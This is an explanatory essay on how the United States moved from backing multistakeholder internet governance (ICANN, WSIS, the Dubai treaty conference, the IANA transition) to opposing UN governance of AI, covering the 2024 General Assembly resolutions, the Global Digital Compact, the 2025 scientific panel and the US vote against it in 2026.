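# How the United States moved from championing multistakeholder internet governance to rejecting UN governance of AI

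## What did the United States defend when it defended multistakeholder internet governance?

Internet governance means making the rules and technical decisions that shape the internet, such as who may run a domain like .com and how countries deal with spam and cybercrime. From the late 1990s, US officials of both parties argued that companies, engineers and civil society should take part in this work, and that the United Nations should not take it over. In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2025 it told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI. Whether these positions on AI were a change of policy depends on what the earlier internet policy was, and its usual name, multistakeholder governance, does not quite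 describe it.

### Who decides, and who advises

In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in making the rules, and no group has sole authority. In multilateral governance, governments alone make the rules, usually through a treaty or an international organisation. Governance is still multilateral if governments consult companies and campaigners but then decide among themselves. In *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultation*, Alexander (2025), speaking as a former government negotiator, asked the UN to move beyond "performative consultations" towards shared decision-making.

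This history involves four main bodies. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit corporation, coordinates the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body of engineers who write the internet's technical standards. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN-convened meeting where governments and everyone else discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, where governments negotiate treaties and only member states vote.

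Suppose a company wants to open a new top-level domain, the last part of a domain name, such as .shop. At ICANN, registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users work out the policy for accepting such domains, and ICANN's board makes the decision. A committee of governments advises the board, which must consider the advice but may reject it. In a treaty body, governments would decide and the others would advise. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), a panel of 40 set up by the UN Secretary-General, described one such arrangement. A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, would set policy on new top-level domains and on changes to the root zone file, the master list of those domains. ICANN would answer to the council, and companies and civil society would advise it. Much the same people might attend the meetings under either system, but the power to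 accept or reject .shop would move from ICANN's board to governments.

The General Assembly, where much of the later argument over AI took place, is multilateral in this sense. Each of its 193 member states has one vote. Its policy resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states, but it can decide the UN's own business, such as its budget or the appointment of a panel. It adopts most resolutions without a vote, which means only that no state requested one. A state with reservations can let a resolution pass and record its objections, or dissociate itself from particular paragraphs, in a statement called an explanation of position. Any member may instead request a recorded vote, and the UN then publishes how each state voted. Most questions need only a simple majority of those voting yes or no, so one state cannot block a resolution by voting against it.

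### From private leadership to the Tunis bargain

In 1998 contractors to US government agencies still ran the internet's central registries. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, allocated blocks of numerical addresses under a Defense Department contract, and Network Solutions, a company, registered .com names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. President Clinton had told the Commerce Department in 1997 to privatise the system. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the plan in June 1998 in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses*.

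NTIA invited "Internet stakeholders" to form a private non-profit corporation, which became ICANN. It argued that private coordination would be more flexible than government and fast enough to keep up with the internet. A few commenters on the draft wanted the UN or the ITU to run the domain name system, but NTIA answered that "neither national governments acting as sovereigns nor intergovernmental organizations" should take part in managing names and addresses. NTIA's plan let governments advise the new corporation without a vote and restricted official government representation on its board. NTIA also dropped its own proposal to add up to five top-level domains during the transition, because most commenters thought the new corporation should decide.

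This was private-sector leadership with governments as observers, which is narrower than the definition of multistakeholder governance given above. The policy was also narrow in subject, as NTIA wrote that it covered only names and addresses and did not set out a system of internet "governance". The US government was the exception to the ban on governments. It would keep its oversight until the new corporation was stable, which was to be by 30 September 2000 at the latest.

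The Commerce Department kept its oversight role after the date passed. By then other governments had begun to ask why one government should approve every change to the root zone file, and they raised the question at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. The Geneva meeting ended without agreement on this question, so the Secretary-General appointed the working group. Shortly before the group reported, the Commerce Department published NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005). In that statement, the United States said it would "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes" to the root zone file and continue overseeing ICANN. It also promised to support private-sector leadership and dialogue with all stakeholders in several forums rather than one.

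The working group put "unilateral control by the United States Government" first on its list of problems and concluded that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. It could not agree on a remedy and offered four models, three that included a new council led by governments and one that required no new oversight body. Academics also criticized the US position. The Internet Governance Project's *The Future US Role in Internet Governance* (2005) welcomed the American principles as a formal statement of existing policy, but said that the debate had moved on and that US policy must too.

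The European Union then alarmed US officials more by proposing a "new cooperation model" with a larger role for governments. On 7 November 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, whose country held the EU presidency. They objected that the proposal seemed to be "a new structure of intergovernmental control over the Internet", according to a passage reproduced in Joho the Blog's *The Internet's value*. They asked the EU to reconsider, and US negotiators in Tunis told their European counterparts that Washington was determined to keep its oversight, according to Dawn's *US-EU spat could break up Web* (2005). On 16 November the House of Representatives passed *H. Con. Res. 268*, which stated that the root server should stay in the United States and the Commerce Secretary should keep oversight of ICANN.

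How much the letter achieved is uncertain. *Read the letter from Condoleeza that won the internet governance battle*, an article that circulated on a civil-society mailing list, cited unnamed European diplomats in crediting the letter with the outcome, and reported that the EU never raised its intergovernmental forum again. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) was more cautious than its headline, saying in its text only that the letter "may have been" instrumental. In the Tunis Agenda, the closing agreement of WSIS, governments left the existing arrangements alone and asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the IGF, with "no oversight function" and no part in technical operations. In return, critics of those arrangements won statements of principle that policy authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States", that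 all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, and that a process of "enhanced cooperation" should let them exercise that role, though not in day-to-day technical matters. The United States joined the consensus on all of this, conceding a good deal of language but keeping control of the root zone.

### Dubai, 2012

The language came back seven years later, in December 2012, when the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border telecommunications that governments had last revised in 1988. According to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, 151 member states took part and 89 signed the new text on 14 December. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that 55 refused. The United States was one of them, and had announced its refusal from the floor the night before the signing.

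Tamanikaiwaimaro (2012), in *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*, reproduced the briefing at which the head of the American delegation, Terry Kramer, explained why. Kramer gave five grounds:

- The treaty did not make clear enough that it left out internet service providers and the operators of private and government networks.
- Its article on spam opened the way to regulating other content, including political speech.
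- Its commitments on network security were vague, and this was the wrong treaty for them.
- Some governments had sought control over internet names and addresses.
- A resolution attached to the treaty extended the ITU's remit to the internet.

The treaty's text supports some of these grounds better than others. Under Article 1, as printed in the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), the regulations "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications". The spam article calls only for states to "endeavour" to limit unsolicited bulk messages. None of the articles puts governments in charge of internet names or addresses, so Kramer's fourth ground applied more to what other delegations had proposed than to what they obtained. The attached resolution was non-binding, and its most pointed sentence, on the equal role of all governments,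 came from the Tunis Agenda, which the United States had accepted in 2005.

Kramer replied that moving the internet out of the articles and into a resolution did not help, because people would still conclude that the ITU had become involved in internet governance. The dispute was therefore over jurisdiction. Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012) quoted Kramer's statement to the conference that member states should not determine internet policy. That view is hard to reconcile with the "sovereign right of States" in the Tunis text but consistent with NTIA's 1998 position.

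After returning from Dubai, Lawrence Strickling, then head of NTIA, argued that the ITU could not be a true multistakeholder organisation "since only member states have a vote" (Strickling, 2012, *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling*). He complained that even most states had not seen the chairman's compromise until about twenty of them had settled it. He also pointed to a resolution, passed by both houses of Congress without dissent, that called for a "global Internet free from government control". The United States had refused to sign these regulations before, and had signed no version of them until 1973.

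Strickling conceded that only a fairly small group of authoritarian states on the other side feared an open internet. A much larger group, he said, had real problems with spam or investment and took them to the ITU because they knew it best. The ITU's *The following Member States have signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts* supports his account, listing Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and South Africa as well as China, Russia and Iran. Egypt, which Kramer had named the night before among the states with concerns, also signed.

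### Giving up the root zone

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role in the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, which maintain the internet's central registries of names, numbers and technical parameters. ICANN already ran the registries under contract to NTIA, which approved changes to the root zone file. NTIA asked ICANN to bring together everyone concerned to plan how to replace NTIA's role. The plan needed broad community support and had to meet four conditions: support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy the customers of the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would not accept a proposal that replaced its role with "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution".

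UN officials welcomed the news. A UN release in Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014) called it a major step towards the "multilateral" governance that the UN had long advocated, which was the one outcome NTIA had ruled out in its last condition.

In the United States, the argument was over whether the condition against government control would hold. The congressional reactions collected by ICANN (2014) include a warning that "under no circumstances" should the contract pass to a government or government entity. For a time, Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the handover. ICANN's participants spent two years on the plan, which gave the user community powers to remove board members, and NTIA found in June 2016 that it met the conditions. Senator Ted Cruz led a campaign to stop the handover, arguing that Russia, China and Iran would gain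 influence over online speech. In September, Donald Trump's presidential campaign also opposed it, saying that the United States should not turn control of the internet over to the UN. Four state attorneys general sued, but a federal judge in Texas declined to intervene, and the contract lapsed at the end of the month. No government has held the Commerce Department's old role since 1 October 2016.

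The Trump campaign was wrong about who would receive control, but its complaint rested on the same premise as the handover's conditions, that the UN must not control the internet. The two sides disagreed about whether American oversight prevented UN control or provoked attempts to establish it. In June 2018, under the new administration, NTIA asked in a notice of inquiry on international internet policy whether the transition should be "unwound", among other questions, but the administration did not unwind it.

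### The privileged overseer

An obvious objection to the American record up to 2016 is that US officials told other governments that no government should control the domain name system while their own approved every change to its master file. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, welcomed the 2014 announcement but noted that the US government's role had worried others for more than a decade, even though it had not been especially "hands-on".

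Officials replied that their role was procedural, limited to checking and authorising changes in the interest of stability, and that it had always been temporary. In 2014, NTIA quoted its own 1998 paper as evidence that it was temporary. The paper supports that claim, but the government's conduct in between does not. Internet News' *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS* reported in 2005 that the Commerce Department meant to retain its veto over top-level domains "despite earlier pledges" to withdraw, and the principles published that day gave no end date. Some years later, in CircleID's *US in Control of Internet Root Zone*, Meredith Baker, then NTIA's acting head, said there were no plans even to discuss changing the roles. The role was also more than procedural, because officials who could authorise changes could also refuse them, even if they seldom did. Better evidence of the officials'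 good faith is that they eventually gave the power to a private body when they could have kept it.

American oversight was meant to be temporary in 1998, became indefinite in 2005 and ended in 2016. US policy never gave governments as large a share in decisions as the word "multistakeholder" suggests. US officials were content for the UN to host discussions, and they supported the IGF. The U.S. government's *Contribution of the United States of America for the Global Digital Compact*, written for the UN's negotiations on digital policy, called the IGF "the preeminent global body" for discussing internet policy with all stakeholders. In 2024 the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* still contrasted "bottom-up multistakeholder processes" with the "top-down, state-centric mechanisms" that Russia and China promoted, partly through the UN. From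 the 1998 paper through the letter to Straw, the refusal in Dubai and the terms of the handover, American officials consistently opposed control of the internet by governments acting through the UN.

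## What role did the United States want the UN to have in AI before 2025?

The United States made its first commitments on AI governance through groups smaller than the UN. In May 2019 the first Trump administration endorsed the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Under these non-binding principles, AI should be transparent, secure and respectful of human rights. In 2020 the administration joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of states that cooperate on AI research and projects. Neither the principles nor the partnership set up a regulator. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note for the American Society of International Law, lists both among the forerunners of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which American diplomats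 drafted under President Biden.

### Resolution 78/265

Biden's executive order of October 2023 had directed the government to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI, and its phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" went into the resolution's title. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States had turned to the Assembly "to have a truly global conversation" (Lederer, 2024, *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is*). American diplomats negotiated the text for several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba.

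The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), dated 11 March, lists 55 sponsors. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265. By then it had 123 sponsors, including the United States, based on the draft's list and the names read out at the Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024). The Associated Press counted 123 besides the United States. China was among the later sponsors, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called a win for US diplomats. Russia and Cuba did not sponsor it.

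Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", which overstates how much agreement adoption without a vote shows. Mexico's delegate asked to put an explanation of position on record, but the Assembly's president refused because the item had closed.

Most of the resolution's requests are mild. In paragraph 3 the Assembly encourages states, and invites companies, engineers, academics and civil society, to develop "regulatory and governance approaches" to AI, and says governments need to work with the others to do so. Paragraph 6 lists 17 measures for states to promote, "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities", including testing systems before release, letting users and outsiders report faults, and labelling AI-generated content where technically feasible. In paragraph 4 the Assembly asks states to help developing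 countries with money, training and technology. Any transfer of technology is to be "on mutually agreed terms", which Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly meant voluntarily.

The General Assembly gives companies less attention in *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), cited here by its draft number. In paragraph 9, it encourages them to obey the laws that already apply to them and to follow the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard. The resolution uses multistakeholder vocabulary throughout, but only governments adopted the text. US diplomats consulted companies and civil society as it was developed, so by the definitions used for internet governance the process was multilateral with consultation rather than multistakeholder.

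The resolution's firmest language concerns human rights. In paragraph 5, the Assembly calls on states, and where applicable others, to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. But it doesn't name any such systems or assign anyone to identify them, so each government decides for itself whether it is complying.

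The resolution's preamble limits it to AI "in the non-military domain". The United States addressed military AI outside the UN, in the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It drafted the declaration alone and then sought other countries' support. Fifty-four countries had backed it by the time the American Society of International Law published its note.

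The Assembly addresses the UN's own role mainly in paragraphs 10 and 13. In paragraph 10 it calls on UN agencies to improve their response to AI, but "within their respective mandates and resources", which gives them no new powers or money. In paragraph 13 it acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That wording could support either a large role for the UN, because of the word "uniquely", or a small one, because it mentions only contributing to consensus.

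Thomas-Greenfield's speech suggests that the United States wanted the smaller role, at least for UN institutions. She said that the resolution "was designed to amplify the work of existing United Nations entities", and named the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the Human Rights Council. Naming the ITU was consistent with Dubai, where the United States had objected to a treaty and to a wider remit for the agency, because the resolution only takes note of the ITU's yearly AI summit and its database of AI applications. It creates no rules, starts no treaty negotiations and proposes no governing body. The argument over new institutions moved to two later negotiations mentioned in the resolution, on the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and on the review of WSIS in 2025.

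### China's resolution

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a second AI resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. China led this one, which had more than 140 sponsors, and the United States supported it. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said that China was "very appreciative of the positive role" the Americans had played, as Fortune (2024) reported, and called the two resolutions complementary.

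The United States could support the text with little compromise of principle, because it contains nothing that Washington had been resisting. It focuses on helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI. It also excludes military AI, keeps technology transfer to mutually agreed terms, and describes cooperation from the UN system as voluntary. Paragraph 12 supports the UN "in playing a central and coordinating role", but only in "international development cooperation", which is much narrower than AI governance. China could read the call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" as a criticism of American export controls on AI chips, but the phrase did not oblige any country to change anything, and the American resolution had already used it in March.

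The United States and China could agree on what AI should do for poorer countries, but they disagreed about where governments should make decisions on AI. When talks on the Compact opened in early April, a Chinese diplomat had said that the UN "should be the main channel for AI governance" and that member states should drive the process.

### "Premature"

The Global Digital Compact began as a proposal by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, for shared principles on digital technology. In a written submission early in the process, the U.S. government supported the idea but wanted principles without new mechanisms. It argued that some subjects belonged in expert bodies elsewhere in the UN, in multistakeholder processes, or with national and local governments. It also said the Compact should respect the mandates of existing organisations and avoid duplicating them. It described some of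 the Secretary-General's recommendations on digital technology as "problematic" or unlikely to win agreement.

Its section on AI called for a "global, multistakeholder, and multi-sectoral approach" and proposed no institution to carry it out. It recommended judging the risks of AI by the context of its use, as in the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also recommended "respecting a range of national and international approaches to governance". Under its proposal, the IGF, which makes no decisions, would be a key forum for following up on the Compact.

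Guterres had something bigger in mind. In October 2023 he set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose interim report that December argued for a central UN role in governing the technology. On 25 March 2024, four days after the Assembly adopted the American resolution, the advisory body briefed member states on what it wanted:

- A scientific panel that would report every six months on advances in AI and warn of risks.
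- A high-level group that would meet every year to discuss governance.
- A forum outside the UN for harmonising technical standards.
- A public-private partnership to share skills and technology with developing countries.
- A global fund with $10 billion to start with.
- A "small, agile" AI office in the UN secretariat.

In a confidential paper that it circulated to other governments, the United States called every proposal for a new UN panel, fund or other mechanism on AI "premature". It argued that governments would first have to agree on what existing UN agencies could not do. Lynch (2024) reported the paper's contents on 25 April in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, for the development news organisation Devex.

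They also objected that a scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions, which could make it "counterproductive". The United States and other delegations said a UN forum on AI governance might duplicate WSIS and the IGF. The paper suggested that the UN's food agency look at AI and food security, and its weather agency at AI and forecasting, which would spread the work across the UN without putting any single UN body in charge of AI. International conversations about AI, and the resulting decisions, "should not necessarily be centralized in the U.N. system".

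The paper is also the best evidence of how Washington understood resolution 78/265. American officials acknowledged the UN's unique role in achieving consensus, but wrote that the resolution "does not conclude that the UN system should be at the center" of governments' work on AI and should not be read as "identifying gaps and calling for new functions". This is a fair reading of the text, but it is harder to reconcile with the speeches, in which Thomas-Greenfield had urged "one united global community, to govern that technology rather than let it govern us". Delegates who took that as an invitation to build something at the UN could reasonably have felt misled a month later.

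Others shared some of the American officials' doubts. Diplomats told Lynch of a turf war inside the UN, where the ITU and UNESCO complained that they already did what the Secretary-General's technology envoy was proposing. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worried that the early draft of the Compact concentrated governance in the Secretary-General's office. The advisory body itself had conceded that it was too soon for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea Guterres had floated in 2023. The American position was softer in public than in the paper. Chris Lu, the ambassador who oversaw the US negotiations, said that the United States was "actively reviewing" the AI proposals and wanted to strengthen existing UN bodies.

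### What the Compact contained

In the negotiations, governments agreed to less than the advisory body had asked for but more than the American paper had allowed. The last of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". Governments agreed to establish a scientific panel on AI that would assess risks and opportunities but make no rules. They also agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would be open to governments and other stakeholders and meet alongside existing UN conferences. They left the details of both to later talks.

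The April draft of the Compact cut the advisory body's proposed $10 billion fund to $100 million, to be paid for by voluntary contributions. CCIA (2024), a trade association for American technology companies, counted three new UN bodies in the final Compact, including one for development funds. But the Compact only called for proposals on voluntary financing, and the European Union stressed that a global fund was "only one potential option".

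More than ten states objected to the Compact during the silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless someone objects by a deadline, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. As the summit opened, Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is attached. The Assembly declined to consider the amendment and adopted both texts by consensus on 22 September 2024.

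Lu explained the American position on 7 October, at the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). Lu said the United States was "proud to have supported" the Compact, but understood it to create no new rights or obligations under international law. On AI, Lu warned against duplication, said that nothing in the Compact required a new UN office for AI, and added, "In fact, the United States does not support such a concept." Lu did not object to the panel or the dialogue. American officials had called any new panel premature in April but gave way within five months, and Lu did not say why. One plausible explanation is that a panel without rule-making power and a dialogue held on the edges of other meetings were easy to concede once the fund had shrunk.

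In the same debate, other governments interpreted the text they had just adopted very differently. Fu said that the UN must keep "the leading role" in international AI governance, and called for universally recognised rules and a mechanism in which all countries could take part equally. Britain wanted UN bodies to "complement, iterate and amplify" work done elsewhere. The European Union wanted human rights and a multistakeholder approach built into the panel and the dialogue. Like Lu, it warned against duplicating other forums, and it named the IGF. American caution about new UN mechanisms was therefore fairly common among Western governments in 2024, although the American paper had been blunter.

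### Support or containment?

This record can be read as support for UN leadership on AI, since a government that wanted to keep AI away from the UN would probably not have done so much there. The Biden administration could have stayed with the OECD and the Group of Seven, where it had only allies to persuade. Instead, it went to the General Assembly, bargained for months with governments it distrusted, backed a Chinese resolution and accepted two new UN processes.

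On the other reading, the administration went to the Assembly early to shape the UN's role and keep it small. Lynch took this view, writing that the resolution was part of an effort "to set parameters" for the UN. The confidential paper strongly supports it, since officials were already using the resolution to argue against new institutions a month after its adoption. The paper may overstate what the administration wanted, because it was written to influence the draft of the Compact, and negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. But Lu repeated its main themes in public in October, when the negotiations were over.

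The documents better support the second reading, that the United States wanted the UN to have a small role in AI rather than none. American officials wanted the General Assembly to endorse principles that resembled their own, and they wanted UN agencies to use AI in their own fields. They were willing to let the UN host discussions and, eventually, scientific assessments. They opposed making it the main body through which governments would coordinate or supervise AI.

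The administration's last major step on AI at the UN was a Security Council meeting on AI and international peace and security. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it on 19 December 2024, when the United States held the Council's rotating presidency. Both Assembly resolutions had left out military AI, though Thomas-Greenfield had said in March that she hoped the first would serve as a model for talks on peace and security. The United States can veto any resolution in the 15-member Council. The meeting was a discussion and produced no resolution.

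## What has the Trump administration rejected at the UN, and on what grounds?

The second Trump administration's first refusal came outside the UN, at an AI summit that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France invited governments to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China. The United States and Britain did not.

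The declaration was non-binding and would have committed signatories to little. Its few concrete measures included a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain's complaint was partly the opposite. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson who said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and neglected harder questions about national security.

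Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. But he also said "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, according to Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). He was arguing about what international rules should contain, and he accepted that there may be some.

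### The Action Plan

The administration set out its policy on international bodies in July 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the plan lists six bodies that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI: the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN.

The OECD and ICANN are surprising inclusions because the first Trump administration had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and Washington had backed ICANN as an alternative to government control of domain names. The White House did not say what ICANN had proposed on AI.

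The White House complained that too many of these efforts called for "burdensome regulations" or for vague codes of conduct promoting "cultural agendas" at odds with American values. It also complained that Chinese companies had influenced some of them in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The White House did not specify which bodies each complaint was about, so it is unclear from the plan which complaints applied to the UN.

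In July 2025, the Trump administration's written policy was to stay in international bodies and argue there over how AI should be governed. The State and Commerce Departments were to "vigorously advocate" for forms of international AI governance that favoured innovation, fitted American values and worked against authoritarian governments.

### Resolution 79/325

A month later, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August as resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had agreed to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, and both are limited to non-military AI.

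The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Secretary-General recommends the members after an open call with published criteria, and the Assembly appoints them. The Panel reviews existing research and writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

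The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. It hears the Panel's report and discusses subjects such as human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of different countries' approaches. Its two co-chairs then write a summary. The resolution provides no new money for either body beyond voluntary contributions.

Earlier drafts of the terms of reference went further, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The June draft's plan for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance proved contentious, and the July draft replaced it with a declaration that governments would negotiate. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue in 2027 will instead consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

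The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. It is unclear whether the United States recorded reservations. The UN press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports statements on AI from Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' Group of 77 and China, and from Denmark, speaking for the European Union. It reports none from the United States, but the summary may not include every statement.

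The United States let the AI resolution create the Panel and the Dialogue without asking for a vote, then called them an overreach six months later. It could have demanded a vote, as it did that same day on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

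At a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control in global governance of AI", according to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* has "and" rather than "in" before "global governance".

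Under the first wording, the United States objected to one way of running global governance, while under the second it objected to global governance altogether. The second is probably the official position, because American diplomats used it the next month in a prepared text, the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). Neither wording defines global governance, which could mean a treaty, a regulator, a panel of scientists or a two-day meeting. Only a treaty or a regulator could plausibly amount to centralised control.

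Kratsios's first reason was sovereignty. He said a flourishing future would come from free citizens, cooperating statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not from "bureaucratic management". This reason bears more directly on the UN than the others in the speech, because it would hold even if the UN wrote excellent rules. It still allows governments to cooperate, which Kratsios endorsed in the same sentence.

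He also argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation. That may be true, but it applies equally to rules made in Washington or Brussels, and it is an argument against the UN only if the UN is going to regulate.

Kratsios added that overregulation "incentivizes centralization" and so makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how, but the White House had quoted Vance in the Action Plan as saying that onerous rules unfairly benefit incumbents. This suggests the reasoning that if only a few large organisations can afford to comply, they will end up controlling AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who had briefed the Council earlier in the meeting, also feared concentrated power, but he thought increasingly capable systems could shift power towards a few companies, countries or individuals unless governments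 had more visibility and control.

Finally, Kratsios said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" were obstacles to progress, but he gave no argument for this. Bengio had just told the Council that researchers do not know how to build AI that will reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. Whether that poses an existential risk is partly a scientific question, and the Assembly had given the Panel the job of assessing the evidence on AI's risks.

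Kratsios offered American exports as an alternative to global governance. He said the United States would make its AI the "global gold standard" and help allies and trading partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology.

### The replies

According to the transcript, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, spoke immediately before Kratsios, although China's position is often presented as a response to Kratsios, including by NBC News. Ma supported the UN "in playing a central role in global AI governance" and welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. China thus had a commercial interest in defending the UN's role, since it could use the UN to press for the technology that the United States was withholding.

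At the launch of the Dialogue the next day, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called the UN "the legitimate and inclusive forum to forge consensus around common interests". This does not answer the question Kratsios raised, because a forum can be legitimate for reaching consensus without having authority over a state that stays outside it.

In response to the American charge, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told NBC News that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into the regulation of AI, and that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions". This is accurate for the two new bodies, but less accurate for what others wanted from the UN. In the same debate, António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and repeated his demand for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate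 without human control. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Kratsios was arguing against real proposals, although the Assembly had adopted none of them in August.

Like the United States, Russia had doubts about a UN body's competence over AI. The Russian delegate questioned how so general a subject fitted the Security Council's mandate, and objected that Western states were overrepresented there. The United States worried instead about authoritarian influence.

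Not all American statements that week were hostile to the UN. On 23 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the White House would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and added, "Hopefully, the U.N. can play a constructive role". When NBC News asked for comment, the State Department repeated the Action Plan's promise to advocate for suitable approaches to international AI governance. The administration evidently still wanted some international arrangements for AI.

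The Trump administration did not want the Dialogue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that no American official attended the launch on 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS interpreted Kratsios's speech as a departure from the Action Plan, because the plan had proposed competing inside international bodies, whereas he wanted to minimise their role. The October statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee supports that interpretation. In it, the United States called efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive, extending its objection to military AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue do not cover.

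### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States first voted against the new arrangements when the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate requested the vote. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

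Ukraine abstained, but its delegate supported the Panel. He had "serious reservations" about one expert, nominated by Russia, who he said managed a leading state-owned bank. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, all close American allies, joined a European Union statement welcoming the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

When the Assembly was deciding who would sit on the Panel it had already established, the American delegate objected to the Panel itself. The delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

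The delegate also objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that a different panel might have been acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with the charge of overreach, because if the UN should not assess AI at all, changing the Panel's members would not resolve the objection.

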